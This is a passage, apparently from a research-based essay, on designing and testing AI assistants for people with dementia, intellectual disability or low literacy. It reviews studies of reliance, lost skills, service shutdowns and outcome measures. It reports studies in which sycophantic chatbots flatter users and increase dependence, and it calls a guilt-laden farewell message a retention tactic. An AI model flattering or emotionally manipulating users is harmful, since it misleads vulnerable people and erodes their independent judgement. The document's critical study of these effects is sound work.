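The subject of the conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional topics scored nearly 9 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, whereas relationship-seeking behaviour by the chatbot added less than 3 points. An advisor on where to live can hardly avoid personal topics. But this measure of reliance included using the AI's information and acting on its advice, which may be what a user should do.

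Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot. The researchers also did not assign how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

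Other findings are mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that compared a companion chatbot with word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

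Personalisation may contribute less to attachment than the habit of talking every day. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some versions had information about the participant, from a survey or from earlier conversations. Participants' views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated exposure, not personalisation. Removing Rosa's profile would therefore be a poor safeguard against attachment, and she would have to repeat herself every morning.

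### Lost skill and lost persistence

In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some participants solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5's help, then lost it without warning and did three more alone. They got 57 per cent of those three right, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped more problems. The true effect is probably smaller than this gap, because weak participants could stay in the AI group by submitting GPT-5's answers, whereas similar people working alone failed the entry requirement.

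A second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI skipped more questions when working alone and scored 76 per cent, against 89 per cent for the others.

Asking the AI for hints seemed better than asking for answers. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later scored 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints or clarification scored 76 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice. The few who said they never used it scored 89 per cent, well above the group that had no AI. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI, so they do not know how long the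 effect lasts.

None of these studies set out to examine people with cognitive limits, and some of the methods would have kept them out.

| Study | Who took part | Difficulty in applying it to Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | Users of Claude | The vulnerability rating combines impaired decision-making with distress and upheaval |
| Kirk and colleagues | Adults chosen to match the UK census | The results are averages for a general population |
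| Fang and colleagues | Adults with an average age of 40, about half in full-time work | Their working and social lives differ from hers |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People able to attend five daily sessions | The researchers excluded people who left very many answers blank or gave nearly uniform ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Adults in the United States, recruited online | The researchers excluded people who failed basic problems |

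A designer therefore can't assume that an effect measured in the volunteers will be the same size for Rosa. Someone who has never managed fractions doesn't lose practice when an AI does them, as people who already have the skill do to a small degree. Rosa may also forget the chatbot between conversations, or become more attached to it than the volunteers did because she has fewer visitors. The safest lessons to apply are those that would do her little harm if they turned out to be wrong, such as leaving out the chatbot's declarations of friendship.

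Individual accounts suggest the benefits can be large. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a user with a learning disability says a chatbot has made life easier, including at work. But another user in the study says relying on chatbots for emotional support has made it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals.

### Recovery, stable limits and decline

Whether an assistant should reduce its help over time depends on what is likely to happen to the user's abilities. Wilkinson and Levy note that builders remove some scaffolding when the work is finished but leave other supports in place to hold the building up. Some users need more support over time.

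| | Recoverable skill | Stable limit | Progressive decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The surgical patient | Jane, if she will always need help with sums | Rosa, if her memory gets worse |
| What happens to the help | It fades | It stays | It grows |
| Mistake to avoid | Doing everything until she loses the habit | Making her practise for ever | Making her fail at what she is losing |

Some patients need help after surgery with tasks they can later relearn or resume. Two days after her operation, such a patient should get direct answers and as much help as she wants. The assistant can note which tasks she used to do and, once she is clear-headed, ask which ones she wants to take back. If she wants to deal with the home-care agency again, the assistant might first draft her messages, then suggest only what to mention, and finally wait until she asks for help. It moves to the next stage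 after a few successes and returns to the previous one after a bad day, without comment.

She should know about this plan in advance and be able to get full help at any time, unlike Liu and colleagues' participants, who lost it without warning. Help with medicines should not be reduced until a clinician agrees. Liu and colleagues cite a school study in which a tutor that guided pupils harmed their later unaided work less than ordinary GPT-4 did. They also warn that features such as Socratic questioning may be only a "band-aid" while full answers remain so easy to get. That warning applies less to someone who has asked for her old tasks back.

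If Jane can't work out whether the expensive tea leaves enough money for fruit, and years of teaching haven't changed that, her limit is stable, and gradually withdrawing help would only make her fail the same sum every week. The assistant should do the sum for her permanently, the same way each time, and should not tell her that she uses it too much. Jane still decides what to buy, which is the part that matters to her.

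Someone may call a limit stable just because nobody has tried to change it. So the assistant should occasionally offer Jane the chance to learn something, especially when she shows an interest, and drop the subject if she says no. Similarly, a person who reads poorly may want lessons, or may just want a letter read aloud.

*Progressive decline.* If Rosa's memory is getting worse, withdrawing help to make her practise would repeatedly confront her with her losses and be unlikely to restore the skill. The assistant should instead add help, but only as she needs it. If she can still make a phone call with the number in front of her, it should show her the number and let her dial. She can learn a new tool more easily now than later, so it makes sense to introduce the large stop button and the printed cards early and then keep them the same.

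She should also say, while she can, which tasks she wants to keep longest and who should take over the others. One day she may be unable to use the assistant, and if nobody else knows her weekly routine by then, she will be worse off than if a niece had helped her and kept notes. If her abilities drop suddenly over a few days, however, the cause may be an infection or a new medicine. Someone should call a doctor, and the extra help should be reduced again when she recovers.

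The assistant often won't know how a person's condition will change. Some people with mild cognitive impairment later test as normal, and Rosa may be one of them. The assistant can offer her a little more to do on good mornings without treating a refusal as a sign of decline. Whether she could manage without help should be tested carefully, not discovered by letting her fail at something important.

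### If the service changes or ends

Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance each year that a company will close Rosa's assistant or change it so much that she has to learn it again. The chance of this happening at least once in five years is then 56 per cent. The 15 per cent is invented, but a designer should plan for such a change as probable.

For people who depend on a chatbot, an update can be as harmful as a shutdown. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes someone who relied on ChatGPT to manage mental health problems and called it "mom". An update changed its replies, and losing that support left the person at high risk. Another user, who is neurodivergent, used it to gather scattered thoughts and explain them to others. They admitted to "a kind of dependency" but said that people underestimate how hard each day is without such help. *From Reliance to Overreliance*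 (2026) found that changes in an AI companion's behaviour could hurt users who had grown used to its attention.

The preparations begin when Rosa starts using the assistant:

- Her profile, contacts and routines exist in plain language that a person or another company's software can use, with a printed copy of the essentials at home.
- Someone she has chosen knows what the assistant does for her and can take over anything urgent, such as medicine reminders.
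- The provider promises several months' notice of a closure and keeps the old version running while she tries the new one.
- Updates leave the voice, the layout and the position of the buttons alone unless there is a safety problem.

How to adapt this depends on how the person's capacity is likely to change. A closure may be a good time for the surgical patient to take back a task, if she is ready. Jane needs a replacement that does the same job before the assistant stops. Rosa may be unable to learn a replacement by then, so a person may have to take over, ideally after working alongside the assistant for a few weeks. Somebody should also tell Rosa plainly that the assistant is stopping and that she did nothing to cause it, and repeat this if she forgets.

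Users who want to leave need the same preparations. If Rosa's niece finds a better service, or Rosa gets tired of using the assistant, the provider should hand over the notes and delete its own copy. A farewell message saying how much the assistant will miss her would be an attempt to keep her as a user.

### Companion chatbots and intellectual disability

Users may treat an AI advisor as a companion even if its designers did not intend it. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than products sold as companions.

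Pennsylvania's Office of Developmental Programs has published *AI Companions*, guidance for people with intellectual disabilities and their carers. It warns that people with intellectual disabilities may be more likely to trust what a companion chatbot tells them, miss its mistakes, become dependent on it, or want fewer relationships with people. The guidance advises carers to use the chatbot together with the person, talk about what it can't do, and agree on limits such as how long to spend on it. It also suggests using the chatbot to discover interests that could lead to meeting people.

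These precautions are sensible, but they come from official advice rather than a trial. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions might particularly help people whose disabilities make it hard to take part in social life, and that users could rehearse difficult conversations with them. Someone with few visitors may lose more from a strict time limit than someone with a busy week. Any limit should exclude practical help, so that Jane doesn't run out of time before she has paid for her shopping.

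Using the chatbot with a carer works best as a way of learning about it. A carer might sit with Jane for the first few conversations and ask it questions they both know the answers to, so that she sees it get one wrong. After that, she should be able to talk to it in private, under whatever oversight she has agreed to. If she keeps telling it about a singer she likes, it could mention that he is playing in town on Friday and ask who she would like to go with.

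## Testing whether the assistant serves these users

Bad advice could score perfectly on the three measures a developer would probably use to test whether the assistant has served Rosa well: whether she is satisfied, whether her choice matches her stated values, and whether she regrets it. She may like the assistant because it flatters her, her stated values may be inaccurate, and she can't regret a choice she has forgotten.

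The problem with satisfaction also affects people without cognitive limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. People who got the flattering version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict.

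### What the standard instruments measure

Researchers who test decision aids most often use the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor published in 1995. It measures how unsure people feel about a choice, and whether they feel informed, clear about their values and supported. Scores run from 0 to 100. According to *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019), people who score 25 or less tend to follow through on a decision, and those who score above about 38 tend to put it off. *Please listen to me*, a study of older people and carers making housing decisions, used the scale for choices much like Rosa's.

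The original has 16 statements and requires about eight years of schooling to read. A version for people with low literacy asks ten questions, which they answer with yes, no or unsure. *Individualized patient decision-aid for immunosuppressive drugs in women with lupus nephritis* gives the scoring: 0 for yes, 2 for unsure and 4 for no, with the total multiplied by 2.5. Someone who says yes to everything therefore scores zero, the best possible result, so this version does not guard against acquiescence.

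There is little evidence that either version works for people with cognitive limits. Pozzar and colleagues tested the short one on men with prostate cancer, about four in five of whom had studied beyond high school, and knew of only one earlier study of its measurement properties. Even in this group, answers to the questions about support were barely related to one another. In *Advance care planning information intervention for persons with mild dementia*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2020) used an adapted version of the full scale with 40 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Its internal consistency was 0.96 out of 1, which shows only that people answered the different questions in similar ways. The figure would also be high if some of them had a stronger habit of agreeing than others.

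A small Australian study shows how the scale can mislead. Carmody, Potter and colleagues (2014), in *Development and pilot testing of a decision aid for drivers with dementia*, gave 12 drivers a booklet about when to stop driving. Their average conflict score fell from 22.5 to 7.5, and they were very satisfied with their decisions. However, their average knowledge score hardly changed (5.3 to 5.8 out of 10), and the number who were unsure what to do rose from one to three. The study had no comparison group. Carmody and colleagues considered the results promising, but the same results would fit a booklet that reassured people without teaching them much. In *Validating care and treatment scenarios for measuring decisional conflict*, older people who were more anxious reported more conflict, so an assistant might lower the score just by soothing people.

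The Decision Regret Scale has five statements, including "It was the right decision" and "I regret the choice that was made". Two of the five are negative, to guard against people agreeing with whatever they read. Someone who strongly agreed with all five would get a meaningless score of 40 out of 100, but a researcher could see the contradiction in their answers. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) found that patients' scores were fairly stable when they answered again (0.71, where 1 is perfect). But every statement refers to a past choice, which Rosa would have to remember. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) found more regret among students who favoured a rational style of deciding, so low regret may mean that someone thought less about the choice.

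Researchers measure the match between values and choice in many ways, and *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* (2014) found no standard criteria. Yılmaz and colleagues checked whether each person preferred the treatment favoured by the feature that person had ranked first, or by the second-ranked feature if the first was survival. This kind of test assumes that the stated priority is accurate, so it can't detect the barrister's mistake about himself.

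The measures can also give conflicting results. In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, a trial about whether to have a heart pump fitted, decision support improved patients' knowledge and the match between their choices and their values, but made no significant difference to decisional conflict or regret. Developers have to choose a measure before seeing the results, because afterwards they could often find a flattering one.

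Who answers the questions also matters. Moussaoui, Crofts and colleagues (2025) tested picture cards about managing periods with 18 young people who had developmental disabilities, in *“Changeons les Règles!”*. The median conflict score fell from 40 to 15, but in 12 cases the carer had used the cards alone, so the drop may mostly reflect how carers felt. Some dementia studies, such as the trial in *Supporting breast cancer screening decisions for caregivers of older women with dementia*, openly measure the carer's conflict. That is reasonable for a carer's decision aid, but it couldn't show that an assistant had helped Rosa.

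### Five checks

A combined test would look at what users understand, what they do and what they say about the assistant. Nobody has validated the combination below for an AI advisor.

| Check | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the facts of this decision | Rosa knows what she is agreeing to | That she gave those facts any weight |
| The same choice on another day | The answer wasn't a passing mood | That the choice suits her, or is free of the assistant's influence |
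| Comfort or distress after acting on it | She can live with the result | That another choice would have been worse |
| Judgments by people who know her | The choice fits her life as others see it | That they are right, or impartial |
| Performance when help is briefly withdrawn | She has kept a skill | Why she lost one, if she did |

Rosa should be able to look at her printed card during the factual questions, because she will have it when she decides. Researchers should publish the questions. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (2013) found that 36 of 59 knowledge tests were each written for a single study, which makes results hard to compare.

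The stability of a user's answers needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If Rosa's answers to a two-way choice reflect her settled wish 80 per cent of the time, she will give the same answer on three separate days 52 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent reliability, she will do so 28 per cent of the time, and someone answering at random would do so 25 per cent of the time. Three matching answers from one person are therefore weak evidence of a settled wish, though a clear difference between two large groups of users would be informative. If a group's answers are steadier only because its members always saw the same option first, that shouldn't count as a success.

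Observers should record how Rosa sleeps, eats and spends her day for a couple of weeks before she moves, or they will have nothing to compare with. They should look again after the first few weeks, since almost any move is upsetting at first. Ideally, the observers don't know which assistant she used. Her niece and a friend should give their opinions separately and before hearing what the assistant recommended.

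The withdrawal check needs the same warning and easy return to full help as any planned reduction, and it should never put Rosa's medicines or savings at risk. If she does worse without help than she did a year ago, the cause may be memory decline rather than the assistant, so researchers need a comparison group of similar people who never had it. If Jane does poorly at sums without help, that is not a sign that the assistant has harmed her.

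Combining the five results into one score would hide what went wrong. Suppose Rosa understood the terms, chose Mill House three days in a row and has slept badly there for two months. Better explanations wouldn't help her, but a quieter room or going home might. The assistant would still have failed if she were happy there but never knew that help took forty minutes to arrive.

### Measuring influence

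Rosa could understand a choice, repeat it and enjoy the result, and still have made it only because the assistant nudged her. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning users to different advice. They might offer everyone the choice of a free outing to a garden or a concert. One version of the assistant would favour the garden and the other, otherwise identical, would favour the concert.

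Suppose 90 per cent of users choose the garden when the assistant favours it, and 40 per cent choose it when the assistant favours the concert. Because users got one version or the other at random, the difference of 50 percentage points is due to which option the assistant favoured. If nobody chooses an option just to defy the assistant, then 40 per cent of users would choose the garden either way, 10 per cent would choose the concert either way, and 50 per cent would choose whatever the assistant favoured. The test doesn't reveal which users are in each group.

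A third version that recommends nothing would show how much each recommendation influences users. If 65 per cent of its users chose the garden, the other two versions influenced users equally. If 88 per cent did, nearly all the influence came from the advice to go to the concert.

There is nothing wrong with following advice when the options are equally good, so a second round could be more informative. The assistant would recommend a noisy concert to one group and a quiet concert to another, both made up of people who had said they dislike noise. If both groups followed the advice equally often, they would be deferring to the assistant without checking its advice against what they want.

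Results on outings or imagined dilemmas may not carry over to a house sale. In two studies by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale when they read about an imaginary conflict, but by about one point when they discussed a real one. The studies differed in other ways, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that an effect will be as large in real life as in a hypothetical test.

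### How many people the test needs

If half the users would choose the garden under one version, researchers might want to detect a rise to 65 per cent under the other. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and ask for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These two standards supply the 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual approximation for the number of people in each group:

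(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives 170. If a quarter of participants drop out, as happened early in the Swedish trial of Talking Mats, researchers have to recruit about 227 per group. A 50-point effect like the one above would need only about 14 people per group, but a five-point effect would need about 1,565. A study with 170 per group that finds no difference hasn't shown that the assistant is neutral, because its margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

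The study needs fewer people if each makes several choices, but the reduction is limited because someone who follows advice once is likely to follow it again. If each person makes five choices, and the correlation between one person's choices is 0.3, the study needs 2.2 times as many choices (1 + 4 × 0.3) as it would with one choice per person. That is 374 choices per group, which 75 people could provide.

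### Simulated users

Finding even 75 people with moderate dementia for each group is slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to have a language model play the users. To test cognitive training games, *LETGAMES* (2026) had both GPT-4o and healthy people who had read background material on dementia play patients with cognitive impairment. *DemMA* (2026) built simulated dementia patients and had language models and human experts judge how lifelike they were.

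Simulated users differ from real ones even in ordinary customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely expressed real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The simulators also rated the assistant more favourably than people did. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so general improvements in models may not close this gap.

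These faults would be serious in a test for Rosa, because she gives information in pieces and one of the test's main purposes is to find out whether the assistant notices her confusion. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) warns that simulated behaviour may be stereotyped, and that systems may do well in simulation but fail in real care. A simulator built from a textbook description of dementia mostly tests whether the assistant suits that description. It also can't live through real events, such as a bad night at Mill House.

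Simulation is still useful before real people take part. Developers can check that the stop button works after every possible reply, or that a shortened tenancy summary always includes the notice period. They can also give a simulated user a known preference and check whether the value profile matches it, which is impossible with Rosa because nobody has an independent record of what she values. Once the assistant passes these tests, it is ready for a small, supervised trial with people.

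### Consent to the research

Agreeing to a study is a decision like any other, so researchers should explain it in short steps, check the facts that matter and ask again on another day. Huang and colleagues obtained written consent and asked carers to confirm that the person understood the study and wanted to take part. If someone became distressed or distracted, the interviewer offered a reminder or a break, and ended the interview if that didn't help. When a young person could form a judgement but not give formal consent, Moussaoui and colleagues sought their agreement as well as a legal representative's consent. If the young person couldn't form a judgement, the representative decided.

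Before the influence test, Rosa should be told that the assistant may favour one outing for no particular reason, though not which one. Knowing this may make her more cautious than usual, so the study could underestimate the assistant's influence, but the alternative is to deceive people who are already easy to mislead. Afterwards, someone should tell her which outing it favoured and let her change her mind. If she pushes the tablet away halfway through, the session ends, even if she or someone else has signed a consent form.

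Carers can also keep people out of a study. Huang and colleagues lost 16 potential cases because the relative wouldn't take part, and they stopped collecting data from both members of a pair if either withdrew. Rosa should be able to bring a friend instead of her niece, or come alone if she can consent. Carmody and colleagues, who required written consent and the ability to read English, point out that restrictive studies often exclude people with cognitive impairment. If tests of the assistant used similar rules, developers would be selling it to people on whom nobody had tested it.

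### Results for each group, and who chooses the measures

An assistant can perform well on average but serve one group badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete shopping tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. It succeeded on 45 per cent of tasks for American participants overall. Among those aged 55 and over, it succeeded on 52 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 33 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated users were also a worse guide to AAVE speakers, so testing with them would have made the gap harder to detect.

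Developers should therefore report results by type of limit and by severity, and say how many people in each group dropped out or had a carer answer for them. People with dementia, intellectual disability, alexithymia or low literacy need separate figures, as do people like the barrister, who have no diagnosis. Four types of limit at three levels of severity make 12 groups, and an influence test with 170 people in each group for each of two versions would need 4,080 participants. Few developers will manage that, but they can publish results for the small groups with wide margins of error and avoid claiming that the assistant suits people they hardly tested.

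Disabled people should help to choose the measures before the study begins. A panel of two clinicians and two academics produced Carmody and colleagues' booklet, and nine experts reviewed it. People with dementia first used it in the pilot study, after the researchers had chosen what to measure. Jane might care most about whether she bought her own shopping, which no regret scale would record, while her sister might care most about whether Jane overspent. *Development of a core outcome set for the evaluation of interventions* describes work on an agreed list of outcomes for aids that help relatives decide whether an adult who lacks capacity should join a trial. Studies of assistants that disabled people use need a similar list, and disabled people should have enough votes to reject a measure that only reassures carers. They need pay, accessible papers and enough time to take part. If people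 can't join a meeting, researchers must rely partly on closely observing what pleases and upsets them.

### When to stop

The same group should agree on the conditions for stopping before launch, when the developer has less to lose by accepting them. They might include these:

- The assistant contributes to a serious harm that can't be undone, such as an unwanted house sale.
- Advice that conflicts with what users have said they want moves their choices by more than an agreed limit, perhaps 15 points.
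- Any group understands less, or is more distressed, than similar people with ordinary support.
- An updated model fails a test that the previous one passed.
- Nobody is available to take over when the assistant hands a decision to a person.

A trial is unlikely to reveal rare harms. If none of 340 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the number of participants. Among 10,000 users, that would be nearly 90 people. The developer therefore has to keep checking for harm after launch, and can't rely on complaints from users who may not remember what happened. An independent person could visit a random sample of users each month.

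If the recommendations turn out to be the problem, the developer can withdraw only the recommendations that same day and leave Rosa her reminders, her notes and the phone number of someone who knows her.
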